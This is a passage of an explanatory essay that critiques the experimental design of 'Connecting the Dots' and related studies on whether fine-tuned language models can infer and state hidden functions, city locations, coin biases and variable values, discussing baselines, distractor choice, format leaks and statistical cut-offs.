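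In the discussion of *Connecting the Dots*, a commenter argued that the model doesn't need to have seen the exact function before. GPT-4 can answer questions about x − 176 when given it in a prompt, so it must have some internal representation of it. Fine-tuning would only have to connect the new name to this representation, and the model could then use its existing abilities. On this account, the large constants show that the connection can be quite specific, but the model still relies on its general familiarity with addition.

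The researchers similarly guess that the model comes to represent each name in a way that encodes its value. However, one of them replied that the models were much more reliable at predicting outputs than at stating what they had learned. Evidently, a model can connect a name to the right calculation and still fail to state it correctly.

### Whether the model works out the function when asked

A fine-tuned model might also give a correct definition without having stored the function itself. It could memorize many input-output pairs during training, then recall a few when asked for a definition and work out the rule from them. Treutlein and colleagues argue that this is unlikely, because GPT-3.5 is bad at finding the rule even when the pairs are in its prompt.

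They tested this by giving a model with no fine-tuning 10, 100 or 200 training examples in its prompt and then asking it the same questions. The examples covered only the functions in the question, and the model was not allowed to reason step by step. It did worse overall than the fine-tuned model. They reason that if GPT-3.5 can't reliably find the rule from examples it can see, it is unlikely to find it from examples it has to recall first.

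For the arithmetic functions, this argument is weaker than it sounds, because GPT-3.5 with examples in the prompt scored above the baseline on every kind of question and scored higher on composition than it did after fine-tuning. It could therefore work out something about the functions without fine-tuning. The comparison suggests that this ability doesn't explain all of the fine-tuned model's success, but doesn't rule out that it explains some.

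The amount of evidence was also unequal, since the fine-tuned model had seen thousands of relevant examples. This probably matters less than it seems to, because two pairs are enough to determine a function like 3x + 2 if its form is known, and the scores on definitions hardly changed between 10 and 200 examples. But *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen and Chaudhry, 2025) reports the opposite ranking, finding that when the amounts are equal, models can generalize more flexibly from examples in the prompt than from fine-tuning. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their tasks to demonstrate learning from fine-tuning and did not optimize the prompts that contained examples.

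A bigger problem is that the comparison involves two different models. The model given examples in its prompt had not been fine-tuned, and it was a newer version of GPT-3.5, because the older version's context window could not hold 200 examples. Training on 96,000 examples may teach a model general skills, such as expecting an unfamiliar six-letter name to stand for simple arithmetic, which could help it work out a rule from recalled pairs. A fairer test would give the fine-tuned model some pairs from a twentieth function, under a new name, and ask for a definition. If it still did badly, the recall explanation would be hard to defend.

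A poor written definition also doesn't prove that the model inferred nothing from the examples. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) tested several models on "off-by-one addition", in which every sum in the prompt is one too high. All the models picked up the extra +1 to some degree and applied it to new sums. But they only had to use the function, which is often easier for a model than stating it.

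Other results support the claim that models find it hard to infer rules from a prompt. *MatheMagic* (2025) tests models on arithmetic with altered rules. Most of them did better with the rule and no examples than with no rule and 512 examples, which is more than GPT-3.5 received. The models behaved differently when the examples followed no consistent rule, so they were evidently taking the examples into account rather than dismissing them as mistakes.

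It is less clear how far the argument extends to newer models. In preliminary experiments, Treutlein and colleagues found that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at learning from examples in the prompt on all their tasks. The better a model is at this, the weaker its success after fine-tuning is as evidence that it had stored the rule beforehand. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison for each model.

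The timing of the inference matters little for ruling out guesses, however, because a definition that the model works out from recalled pairs still depends on what it learned in training. Evans counts inference both during training and while answering as out-of-context reasoning. The timing does matter for the stronger claim that training leaves the model with a representation of the function itself. The large-constant run offers some support for that claim, because the model saw few pairs more than once and so had less chance to memorize them. The steering vectors that Wang and colleagues trained are more direct evidence, because adding one only where the function's name appears is enough to make Gemma 3, an open model from Google, describe the function.

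## Hidden cities: popular answers and the choice of wrong options

A model is unlikely to guess x + 883, but it could easily guess Paris. In the Locations experiment from *Connecting the Dots*, the model has to work out which city each of five codes, such as "City 50337", stands for. The answers are Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos.

### Learning a city from distances

Each training example requires the model to output a distance or a direction, for example that Santiago and City 50337 are 11,800 km apart, or that City 50337 is north of Kinshasa.

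Treutlein and colleagues compared each hidden city with 500 known cities, all at least 2,000 km away, because a nearby city would reveal the location. They added random noise of up to 200 km to each distance so that the model could not match the numbers to distances it had already memorized. They rounded the distances to the nearest hundred and gave about half of them in miles. Five phrasings of each distance question and five of each direction question make 5,000 examples per hidden city. Comparing the hidden cities with each other and with themselves adds 45 more for each, for a total of 25,225 examples across all hidden cities.

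Each distance is vague, but by a rough calculation, someone who combined all 500 properly could place the city to within ten or twenty kilometres. If the model confuses two cities that are further apart than that, the data contained enough information to tell them apart.

The experiment used ten training runs on GPT-3.5 and five on GPT-4, each with new codes, phrasings and known cities. When asked which city a code stood for, GPT-3.5 gave the right name 56% of the time. On multiple-choice questions about a common food in the hidden city, it gave the right food an average probability of 57% when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries, compared with 20% for blind guessing. GPT-4 did much better on questions about the hidden cities.

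GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning did no better than its baseline on these questions, even with up to 200 training examples in the prompt. So the fine-tuned model is less likely to be working out its answers from recalled examples here than with the arithmetic functions.

The model's error on new cities at least 2,000 km away averaged 283 km, but oddly it did worse on closer ones, including some that should have been easiest. A model that can say that City 50337 is Paris should be able to give its distance from London. Treutlein and colleagues think the model probably had trouble producing distances outside the range it had trained on. With the arithmetic functions, by contrast, the model predicted outputs more reliably than it stated the rule.

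### The pull of famous cities

When the hidden city was Ankara, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. Yet Treutlein and colleagues report that the model can tell London from Paris. Fame is a more likely explanation for this difference than distance. Both pairs of cities are about 350 km apart, but London and Paris are both famous, while Istanbul is much better known than Ankara.

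For example, suppose the hidden city is Ankara. The model's prior favours Istanbul over Ankara by 20 to 1, and what it learned in training favours Ankara by 5 to 1. It will still answer Istanbul four times as often as Ankara, although it has learned something true about the location. If the hidden city is Paris, a model that has learned only that the city is somewhere in northern France will probably answer correctly, because its prior favours Paris.

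Treutlein and colleagues chose large, famous cities for this reason. The choice made learning easier to see, because the prior no longer hid it, but it also made guessing easier. (Wang and colleagues also used a famous city, Tokyo, in their test of this task on Gemma 3.)

Repeating the training run doesn't help, because every run used the same five cities. The ten runs average over codes, phrasings and the order of the data, but any tendency of GPT-3.5 to output "Paris" would affect all ten. Choosing new cities for each run, including some obscure ones, would have tested for this. The result for Ankara suggests that the scores would have been lower.

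Models tend to converge on the same default answers. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of various categories, such as a tree or a tool. In 28 of 96 categories, a single answer accounted for at least 80% of all replies. GPT-3.5 gave the panel's most common answer about 60% of the time. The evidence for cities is second-hand. *AI Geography Explained*, The Prompt Index's summary of research on how models depict geography, reports that eight of eleven models leaned heavily toward Paris as an example of a city.

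But default answers depend on the exact wording, as with Qwen's preference for "apple". Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, put 4,442 open questions to four models, then asked each again in 30 everyday scenarios. Only about a quarter of the strong defaults persisted. Olmo 3 7B answered 42 in 73% of replies when told to choose a random number, but in only 13% when the request was part of a scenario such as a raffle. Its preference for the monarch butterfly hardly changed. "Name a city" is therefore a poor way to measure how often a model would say Paris when asked about City 50337. To measure this, the experimenter has to use the same wording as in the test.

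That wording includes an instruction that accompanied every training and test prompt. It says the model works for a GPS company that "encodes cities around the world with a unique ID" and has access to the real names. This is a format leak, since it tells the model that the answer is a real city. The instruction doesn't favour Paris over Lagos, but a model that has been told the answer is a city, but hasn't learned which one, is likely to name a famous one.

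### How far guessing could get

Popularity alone can't explain the 56%. Suppose that the model ignores the code and always draws its answer from the same distribution. Its average score over the five codes is then

(p(Paris) + p(São Paulo) + p(Tokyo) + p(New York) + p(Lagos)) / 5 ≤ 1/5

because the five probabilities can't add up to more than 1. A model that says Paris every time is right about one code and wrong about four. To score above 20%, its answer has to depend on the code.

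However, a model that had learned only which continent a city is on could often answer correctly by naming a famous city there, because the five cities are on five different continents and each is among the most famous on its continent. The evidence against this explanation comes mainly from the multiple-choice questions, where the experimenters could include other cities from the same region as wrong options.

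### What each set of wrong options tests

Every multiple-choice question had four distractors. For questions about the city's name, Treutlein and colleagues chose them in four ways:

| Distractors | Example for Paris | Guess they guard against | What could still lead to the right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The other hidden cities | São Paulo, Tokyo, New York, Lagos | Naming the same famous city for every code | Knowing the continent |
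| Very populous cities | Shanghai, Kinshasa, Lagos, Istanbul | Picking the biggest city | Knowing the continent, or spotting the odd one out |
| Capitals of nearby countries | Amsterdam, Luxembourg, Berlin, London | Picking any city in the right region | Preferring the most famous capital |
| Cities in the same country | Marseille, Toulouse, Lyon, Nice | Picking any city in the right country | Preferring the most famous city |

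Using the other hidden cities as the wrong options protects best against popular answers. All five codes then have the same list of options, so a model that ignores the code averages at most 20%, whichever city it prefers. But the question requires very little knowledge of geography.

The model may also be able to answer the question by elimination. The other four hidden cities are all more than 2,000 km from Paris, so they could have served as known cities in the training examples for Paris. Unless Treutlein and colleagues excluded them, the model may have seen City 50337, which stands for Paris, compared by name with Tokyo, New York, Lagos and São Paulo, but never with Paris. GPT-3.5 probably wouldn't use such a cue. Choosing distractors within 2,000 km of Paris removes it, because the training data never compare City 50337 with those cities either.

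The populous distractors are less useful than they look, because the places models name most readily aren't always the largest. The country distractors were China, India, the United States and Indonesia. When Parikh asked for a country, the models named the United States twice in 820 answers, and most of the rest were countries such as Japan, France and Canada. If GPT-3.5 has similar preferences on the Locations question, it might choose France because France is the most popular of the options.

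Distractors from the same country require the most precise knowledge of the location but give the least protection against guessing by popularity. All five hidden cities are the largest in their countries, so a model that always picks the largest city on the list is always right. GPT-3.5 could pick out the right city from these lists, but only its improvement over the untrained model is evidence of learning. A harder test would hide Lyon under a second code and offer the same five French cities for both codes. The model would probably struggle, since Treutlein and colleagues found that it had trouble distinguishing Paris from a small French city.

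The food questions test whether the model can combine the hidden fact with knowledge it already had. Choosing boeuf bourguignon over beef Wellington requires knowing which country the coded city is in and what people eat there. Treutlein and colleagues had GPT-4 list 20 common foods for each country and kept only those that GPT-3.5 could match to the right country, so a wrong answer is unlikely to come from ignorance about food. But the model doesn't need to identify the city, because the answer would be the same for any French city.

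### The country in the middle

Treutlein and colleagues found that country questions were too easy, even for a model with no fine-tuning, when the wrong options were the countries nearest to the right one. For France, these might include Belgium, Luxembourg, Germany and Switzerland. Models tend to choose the country that the others surround, so the options meant to prevent guessing helped the model guess correctly.

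Other multiple-choice tests have similar problems. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in such tests, gives the example of a question with only one drink among its options, which a model can pick as the odd one out without reading the question. Some models also infer the question from the options. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined the written reasoning of models that saw only the options of school science questions. When the models chose correctly, the question they had inferred matched the real one 83% of the time, compared with 9% when they chose wrongly. GPT-3.5 had to reply with a single letter, so it could not write out its reasoning, but a list of France's neighbours makes a similar inference easy.

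Treutlein and colleagues fixed this by building the list around a different country, Belgium. Its five nearest countries, which include France, became the options: the Netherlands, Luxembourg, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. The country in the middle is now Belgium, which isn't on the list. They chose the nearby capitals and the foods from neighbouring countries the same way.

This works because one rule produces all five options, so the rule doesn't single out the right one. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) recommends such uniform design in general. Its main cautionary example is HellaSwag, a commonsense test in which people wrote the right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones. Of the tests in which researchers have hidden the question, HellaSwag has the highest known scores from the options alone.

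By this standard, the populous distractors are still flawed. Shanghai, Kinshasa, Lagos and Istanbul were all chosen by one rule, while Paris is on the list only because it is the answer. The fix may also work less well for the United States, which has few neighbours and would probably be listed with much smaller countries.

### All 120 orders

Models may also prefer a particular letter or position. To cancel this out, Treutlein and colleagues asked each question with its five options in all 120 orders. The right answer appears in each position 24 times, so a model that always chooses A scores exactly 20%.

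Changing the order does nothing about popularity, since Paris is just as famous in position E as in position A. It also doesn't add much evidence. Each run answered 600 prompts for every type of city or country question, but these were 120 versions of the same five questions. (The food questions had 1,800 prompts because each city had three different sets of foods.)

### Two baselines and the treatment of refusals

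For multiple-choice questions, Treutlein and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with the untrained one, which saw the same options in the same orders. For free-form questions, which the untrained model mostly refused to answer, they essentially used the swapped-name baseline.

One baseline measures the prior before fine-tuning and the other measures it afterwards, when the model's default answers may have changed. When Vo and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give more varied answers, the share of questions with a strong default that depended on the wording fell by 10.3 percentage points, and the share with a default that persisted when the question was reworded fell by 4.5 points. Fine-tuning on thousands of sentences about cities could likewise make GPT-3.5 more or less likely to choose Paris, and the baseline from before fine-tuning would not show this change.

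A swapped-name test would show whether the model prefers Paris as an answer after training. The experimenter could ask a multiple-choice question about Tokyo's code but offer the five French cities as options. None is correct, so usually choosing Paris would indicate a preference for it. The improvement on Paris's own code would then be easier to interpret.

Refusals also affect the free-form scores. Treutlein and colleagues sampled 100 answers for each code and calculated the share that were correct after leaving out refusals. If a model refuses 40 times, correctly says Paris 30 times and names other cities 30 times, it scores 50%, although only 30% of its replies were correct. GPT-3.5's success rate would therefore be at most its reported 56% if refusals counted as failures.

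Leaving out refusals makes sense for measuring how often the model is right when it names a city. But a model that refuses whenever it is unsure will get a higher score than one with the same knowledge that always guesses. The multiple-choice scores don't have this problem, because they are the probability of the correct letter out of everything the model might write next. Any probability of starting a refusal lowers the score.

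The alternative is to keep every reply in the denominator. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests whether harmful examples in a prompt make a model misbehave more generally, counts answers removed by its filter as cases without misbehaviour, because excluding them could remove different numbers of answers from the two conditions it compares. With its financial examples, the difference between the conditions was 30.0 percentage points when the filtered answers were counted and 31.7 when they were excluded, so the choice hardly mattered. It could matter much more for the hidden cities, because fine-tuning may change how often a model refuses as well as what it knows.

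## Biased coins: comparing models trained on different data

The Locations experiment used the same five hidden cities in every run, but the Coins experiment, also from *Connecting the Dots*, varied the hidden value. Half of the models trained on coins that land on one side 70% of the time, and the other half on coins that do so 80% of the time. Both groups then answered the same questions. An answer that models tend to guess anyway should be equally common in both groups, so a consistent difference between them has to come from the training data.

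### One flip per example

Each run had four coins with names such as `KLS`. Two were fair, one favoured heads, and one favoured tails by the same amount. Every training example contained the result of one flip. In the simplest kind, the model read a short program that flipped `KLS` and printed the outcome, and had to answer H or T. In another, the program printed "success" or "fail" depending on whether the flip matched a bet. There were 15 kinds of program and 100 examples of each kind per coin, for a total of 1,500 flips of each coin. Treutlein and colleagues trained 24 GPT-3.5 models and 8 GPT-4 models this way, and each model went through its examples four times.

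A single flip is very weak evidence. Someone who answers 0.8 after heads and 0.7 after tails will be right only 55% of the time. Treutlein and colleagues therefore calculated how many flips anyone would need to tell the two biases apart. Suppose that a coin lands heads with probability 0.7 or 0.8, and that both are equally likely beforehand. After n flips, the best rule is to answer 0.8 if the number of heads, H, reaches some threshold τ. The error rate of this rule is

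½ P(H ≥ τ | 0.7) + ½ P(H < τ | 0.8)

For each number of flips n, the threshold is the number of heads that minimizes the error rate. With ten flips, the best possible rule is wrong about 35% of the time. The error rate first falls below 10% at 122 flips and below 5% at 200. With 122 flips, a 0.7 coin gives about 85 heads on average and a 0.8 coin about 98, and the best threshold is 92. The 0.7 coin still reaches 92 heads about 11% of the time, and the 0.8 coin falls short about 9% of the time.

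This makes it hard to argue that the model recalls a few training examples when asked and works out the answer from them, because it would have to recall and count dozens of flips. In addition, GPT-3.5 failed at the coin questions when it was given training examples in its prompt instead of being fine-tuned on them.

### An answer that every model preferred

To test whether a model knew the size of the bias, Treutlein and colleagues told it that they had flipped `KLS` 100 times and asked whether 70 or 80 heads was more likely. They also asked about tails and swapped the order of the options.

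Every model preferred 80, which was correct for the models trained on 0.8 coins and wrong for those trained on 0.7 coins. If the experiment had used only 0.8 coins, all 32 models would have answered correctly, but their answers would not have shown that any of them could tell 0.8 from 0.7.

The evidence is in how strongly the models preferred 80. Let q₈ be the average probability that models trained on 0.8 give to the answer 80, and q₇ the same for models trained on 0.7. The average probability of a correct answer is then

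½ q₈ + ½ (1 − q₇) = ½ + ½ (q₈ − q₇)

If training made no difference, q₈ and q₇ would be equal and the score would be 50%, however biased the models were toward the number 80. With invented values of 85% for q₈ and 75% for q₇, the score would be 55%. So there can be a consistent difference between the groups even when the score is low.

The scores were above 50% but low, and did not differ between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Yet the models trained on a bias of 0.8 consistently preferred 80 more strongly than the other models did. Treutlein and colleagues could use the probabilities alone to correctly classify 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models by the bias they had trained on.

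### The cut-off between the groups

Suppose that training had no effect on the preference and that each model had an even chance of landing on the correct side of the cut-off. The probability of classifying at least 22 of 24 models correctly would be

(276 + 24 + 1) / 2²⁴ = 301 / 16,777,216 ≈ 0.00002

The three numbers in the numerator give the number of ways to get exactly two, one or no models wrong. For GPT-4, the probability of getting all eight right would be 1/2⁸, or 1/256.

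Both calculations assume that the researchers fixed the cut-off before they saw the results. The obvious cut-off, 50%, would have classified every model as trained on 0.8 and got half of them wrong, so the one that gave 22 of 24 must have been higher. Treutlein and colleagues don't say how they chose it. They may well have looked for the value that separated the groups best, which would make a good result by luck more likely.

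We can allow for this with the GPT-4 models by ranking all eight by how strongly they prefer 80. Some cut-off will separate the two groups perfectly whenever the four models trained on 0.8 take the top four places. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight places, and only one is the top four. If training had no effect, the probability of perfect separation in the predicted direction would therefore be 1/70, or 1.4%, instead of 0.4%. It would be 1/35 if the researchers had also been willing to count perfect separation in the opposite direction.

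The same reasoning works for GPT-3.5, with twelve models in each group. The ranking, from the weakest preference to the strongest, can be treated as a walk that steps up for each model trained on 0.7 and down for each one trained on 0.8. The best cut-off is at the walk's highest point, and it classifies 12 models correctly plus the height of that point. Getting 22 right requires a height of at least 10. By the reflection principle, a standard result about random walks, 276 of the 2,704,156 possible rankings reach that height, so the probability of this happening by chance is about 0.0001. That is nearly six times the probability for a fixed cut-off but still very small. So the GPT-3.5 result, even with two errors, is much stronger evidence than the perfect GPT-4 result, because it rests on three times as many models. The researchers could have made this adjustment for the cut-off unnecessary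 by choosing it on some runs and testing it on others.

The models may have combined fewer flips than the minimum of 122 that Treutlein and colleagues suggest. That minimum assumes a true accuracy of 90%. The observed accuracy was 92% (22 of 24), but with so few models the true accuracy could plausibly be 75%, which would require only about 35 flips, still far more than one example can supply.

### What the models knew about each coin

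The difference between the groups shows that the strength of the bias in the data affected the answer, but not that the models had associated a number with a particular coin. The two unfair coins in each run were equally biased, so a model trained on 0.8 might only have learned that the coins in its data were very uneven, and then leaned toward larger numbers for any coin. Asking the same question about the fair coins would have tested this, as would a run with one 0.7 coin and one 0.8 coin.

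The evidence that the models knew which coin favoured which side is better, because each run included a coin biased each way. One question asks whether `KLS` is more or less likely to land heads. In another, the model must bet either 25 or 75 on heads. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on both questions, since it is right about one biased coin and wrong about the other. A third question lists all four coins and asks which one to use to get heads, or tails, so guessing at random scores 25%. GPT-3.5 generally beat these baselines, and GPT-4 did very well.

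GPT-3.5 failed when asked whether a coin was biased or fair, even though it could often tell which side a coin favoured. The baseline for this question is how often the model calls fair coins biased, so a model that calls every coin biased does not beat it. GPT-4 answered this question well too, although it predicted the flips themselves no better than GPT-3.5. Treutlein and colleagues think part of the difference comes from GPT-4's better general reasoning.

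### The bias in the data and the bias in the model

The models' own predictions make it harder to decide which answer is correct. When a model trains on a coin that lands heads 80% of the time and gives heads a probability of q, its average training loss is

−0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln (1 − q)

The average loss is smallest at q = 0.8, so Treutlein and colleagues expected the models to settle there. But every model trained on such a coin gave heads a probability above 0.9. When the researchers later needed typical values, they used 0.97 for these coins and 0.82 for the 0.7 coins. Predicting 0.97 for a 0.8 coin gives an average loss of 0.73, which is worse than the 0.69 from always predicting 50% and much worse than the 0.50 from predicting the correct probability.

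They don't know why the models overshot. One guess is mode collapse, in which a model puts too much probability on its most likely answer. They suspect this comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common stage in training chat models. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) gives this some support, reporting that instruction tuning narrows a model's range of likely outputs too much. Their other guess is that OpenAI's fine-tuning service does something undisclosed that usually helps but had this side effect on coins.

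Training on random outcomes doesn't always make a model overconfident. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning 12 models to sample from mathematical distributions. One of its two methods trained on randomly drawn answers, much as the Coins experiment did, and brought the models' probabilities closer to the intended ones. But the prompts specified the distribution, so the models did not have to infer it from the outcomes.

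Because of the overshoot, a statement can't exactly match both the training data and the model's behaviour. If a model trained on a 0.7 coin predicts heads 82% of the time and says that 80 heads in 100 flips is more likely than 70, it is wrong about the coin but right about its own predictions. Judged against the models' own predictions, 80 was the better option for every model in the experiment, so their shared preference for 80 could be accurate self-description rather than a popular answer. The fair coins could help here too, because the models should have no reason to prefer 80 for a coin they predict at about 50%. If they still preferred it, that would suggest a habit.

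Models trained on 0.8 should give a higher answer than models trained on 0.7 under either standard (0.8 versus 0.7, or 0.97 versus 0.82), so the comparison between the groups doesn't depend on which standard is right.

### Writing the bias as code

The free-form question is more vulnerable to this problem because the grader has to compare each answer with a particular number. The prompt contains Python code for a general coin, whose `heads` attribute is the probability of landing heads. The model has to write the code for the coin `KLS`, including a value for `heads`. Treutlein and colleagues also tried plain questions such as "What is the probability of coin KLS landing H?", but the code version seemed to work slightly better.

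They sampled 100 answers from each model and counted an answer as correct if it was within 0.1 of the true probability. The coin biased towards heads and the coin biased towards tails each made up a third of the score, and the two fair coins together made up the remaining third. A model that answers 0.5 for every coin therefore scores one third. Its baseline is also one third, because they calculated the baseline by comparing the answers for each coin with the true values of all the coins.

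The question tests whether a model can state the direction of the bias and its rough size without a list of options. With this tolerance, it can't test whether the model can tell 0.7 from 0.8. It accepts answers from 0.6 to 0.8 for a 0.7 coin and from 0.7 to 0.9 for a 0.8 coin, so 0.75 is correct for both. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored above the baseline, but not by much.

The low scores could mean that the models were bad at stating what they had learned, or that they had learned the wrong numbers and stated those. To find out which, Treutlein and colleagues scored the models again with 0.82 and 0.97 as the correct values instead of 0.7 and 0.8, and made the matching change for tails. If the models were accurately describing their predictions, the scores should have risen. On the code question, GPT-4's score rose and GPT-3.5's fell. The multiple-choice scores didn't change. The researchers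 call the result inconclusive.

The 0.1 tolerance would have made the result less clear in any case, because one answer can match two different probabilities. An answer of 0.75 matches both 0.7 and 0.82, and 0.88 matches both 0.8 and 0.97. GPT-4's improvement could also come from a tendency to write extreme numbers such as 0.95 for any coin it classifies as biased, whatever probability it assigns to heads.

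Plunkett and colleagues faced a similar choice with their invented agents. They graded the models' reports against the weights in use, but used the hidden weights as the correct answers when training the models to give better reports. They reasoned that where a model departed from the hidden weights, it was probably relying on common sense, such as the idea that most people want a larger condo. Training it to report the weights in use might then have rewarded it for repeating common sense.

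A learned value is thus a risky standard whenever the model's errors all lean the same way as its likely guesses, as they may for the coins. Comparing models that trained on the same coin but overshot its bias by different amounts would be more informative. If the models with more extreme predictions also stated more extreme probabilities, the coin's bias could not explain the difference, because it was the same for all of them.

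## Unnamed function pairs and hidden bits: what the prompt gives away

The experimenters could ask about the cities, coins and arithmetic functions by name. In the Mixture of Functions experiment, also from *Connecting the Dots*, nothing has a name, so they had to describe what they were asking about, and the description gives away part of the answer.

### Two functions without names

Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned each model on two of five functions: x + 5, x − 1, 3x, x/2 rounded down, and x mod 2. They trained two GPT-3.5 models and one GPT-4 model for each of the ten possible pairs.

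Every model trained on 6,000 short documents. For each document, the researchers picked one of the two functions at random and showed three inputs with that function's outputs. If they picked x − 1, the document might pair 76 with 75, 45 with 44 and −19 with −20. The model has to predict all three outputs. The first could come from either function, so the best prediction gives each function's output a probability of 50%. The first output usually identifies the function, which lets the model predict the other two correctly. The models learned to do this almost perfectly.

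The purpose was to find out whether models need names. A name such as `kwoats` gives the model something to attach a value to and indicates that there is a value to learn. Here, no training document mentions a set of functions. Half the documents label the numbers "x =" and "y =" and the other half don't, partly to stop the model from using the labels in place of a name.

### What the question gives away

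The main test prompt opens like a training document, but the word "redacted" replaces each output. A question and five lettered options follow.

| Part of the prompt | What it gives away |
| --- | --- |
| Three inputs, such as 17, 93 and 88, with redacted outputs | The task turns one number into another |
| "Which of the following functions could I have chosen above?" | The outputs come from functions, and there was a choice between them |
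| x + 5, 3x, x − 1, x mod 2, x/2 rounded down | The answer is among these five |
| "Please choose all that apply" | More than one may be right |

These are format leaks, like the request for a lambda expression in the Functions experiment and the instruction about city codes in the Locations experiment. They reveal more here, though, because the existence of a set of functions was part of what the model was supposed to discover. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the models discovered the underlying structure, but a model could answer this question without having represented its training data as a mixture of functions before it read the prompt.

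The redacted examples are less of a problem because they contain no outputs and so can't reveal which functions the model trained on. They probably help by making the prompt resemble the training documents, which partly substitutes for naming the functions. Treutlein and colleagues included them because doing so improved the results, and they acknowledge that the model still had to associate what it learned with a particular prompt format.

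An answer counts as correct only if it lists exactly the two right letters. The chance of guessing them depends heavily on what the guesser knows:

| What the guesser knows | Answers to choose from | Chance of being right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (a coin toss for each option) | 32 | 3.1% |
| At least two options are right | 26 | 3.8% |
| Exactly two are right | 10 | 10% |
| Exactly two are right, and one particular option is wrong | 6 | 16.7% |
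| Exactly two are right, and one of them is known | 4 | 25% |

The number of functions alone is enough to more than triple the score. A model could also score about 12% without using that number, by ticking each function it trained on 60% of the time and each of the others 30% of the time (0.6² × 0.7³ ≈ 0.12). This model has learned quite a lot about the functions but scores little better than one that picks two at random.

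The scores were poor but above the baseline, which is the average rate at which the models choose any given pair (10% if they always tick two options). As with the swapped-name baseline, a model can't beat this one just by favouring a popular answer, so the scores are evidence that the models had some information about which functions they were trained on.

Low scores are harder to interpret, because models are bad at questions with several right answers even when they know a lot about the options. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 models on such questions. The best, o3, found the complete set of right answers only 42% of the time, although 87.5% of the options it chose were correct. Most models chose too few options.

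Xu and colleagues also measured the effect of telling the model how many answers were right. Averaged over three models, the share of perfect answers rose from 33% to 54%. The share of chosen options that were correct hardly changed (85% before, 83% after), so the hint mainly helped the models choose the right number of options. A model in the Mixture experiment that knew both functions but listed only one would have scored zero. Splitting each question into several questions with one right answer each raised the score to 45.5%. The same change would have given models in the Mixture experiment some credit for knowing one function.

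Treutlein and colleagues also gave the models an input, such as 19, and asked, without listing options, for the largest or smallest value that y could take. For a model trained on x + 5 and x − 1, the answers are 24 and 18. The models could do this to some extent, but a model that ignored the question and predicted an output as it did in training would give each answer half the time, so it would be right 50% of the time without comparing the two functions. Using the answers to other prompts as a baseline wouldn't reveal this, because a different input usually has a different answer.

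### A question whose answer was always two

Another question was how many functions there were to choose from, with the numbers 1 to 5 as options. Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 beat the baseline, but it was a weak one. All 30 models had trained on two functions, so there was no second group with a different right answer, as there was in the Coins experiment.

Treutlein and colleagues therefore used the untrained model as the baseline. They adjusted its output probabilities to force it to answer with a letter from A to E. GPT-3.5 gave the right answer a probability of about 20%, and GPT-4 gave it substantially less.

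A model can score 20% by spreading its answers evenly over the five numbers or by always picking the same letter. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) documents that models tend to favour certain letters. If fine-tuning weakened this habit, the model might start to favour small numbers, and its score would rise even though it had not learned how many functions there were.

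General training on the task could also raise the score more directly. A model that has learned only that the same input can lead to different outputs can rule out the answer 1. Choosing at random from the other four answers would be right 25% of the time, and "two" is a natural guess for anyone who knows only that there is more than one function. A model trained on three functions might also answer "two".

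The untrained model can also score too high to be a fair comparison. In the recipe experiment, Agarwal told models that they had been trained to avoid certain ingredients and asked which common ones they would leave out. The untrained model named at least one of the five banned ingredients in 65% of its answers. Fine-tuned models did so in about 19%. The wording prompted the untrained model to guess, and the banned ingredients were common enough that it often guessed right.

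The number question needed models trained on one, three or four functions. The five functions can form 31 sets, but the experiment used only the ten pairs. Newer work includes such comparisons from the start. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) describes a toolkit that trains models on altered arithmetic and pairs every rule with a control that has the same range of answers but no rule. If the rule is to add 18 to every sum, the control adds a random number from 1 to 18 to each one. The control's score on new sums shows how well a model can do by chance and memory alone.

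### Eight hidden bits

In the Parity Learning experiment, the variables have names again, but their values are harder to work out. The eight variables have random five-letter names, and four equal 1 while four equal 0. Each training example is a short Python program that adds up four, five or six of the variables and prints 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even. If the program adds A, B, C and D and prints 1, then either one or three of them equal 1, but the output doesn't reveal which.

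The programs with five variables are essential because only they would print something different if all eight values were flipped. Every sum of four or six variables would stay odd or even as before.

Repeated variables also make the problem easier than it first appears. Treutlein and colleagues drew the variables with replacement, so a program can contain the same one more than once. If it adds A twice, B twice and C once, the pairs don't affect whether the sum is odd, and the output is the value of C. Repeats cancel to leave a single variable in 5,888 of the 32,768 possible draws of five variables, or 18%. If the three lengths were equally common, the 32,000 training examples included about 240 such programs for each variable. A model that learned to cancel out repeats could have read the values directly from these examples.

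After training, the researchers asked for each value with a Python `print` statement and with a plain question. GPT-3.5 gave the correct value an average probability of 80% over its ten training runs. A model that had learned only that the answer is 0 or 1 would average 50%. The 80% average could mean, for example, that the model had learned 60% of the values and guessed the rest (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8).

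The plain question better tests whether the model can state what it learned. The `print` statement is almost a training example with one variable, so a model could answer it by doing the training task on a shorter sum.

The researchers repeated the experiment with ten runs each of Llama 3 8B and 70B, using LoRA and 384,000 examples. Both models beat the baseline. Surprisingly, the smaller model did better on the direct questions, while the larger one did better on two tests that required using the value, one to fill in a piece of text and the other to choose which of two words to print.

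The prompts, as well as model size, may help explain this pattern. Both tests on which the 70B model did better included worked examples in the prompt, and the direct questions didn't. The larger model may have learned the values just as well but needed examples of the expected kind of answer. Adding worked examples to the direct questions would test this.

### Worked examples and invalid answers

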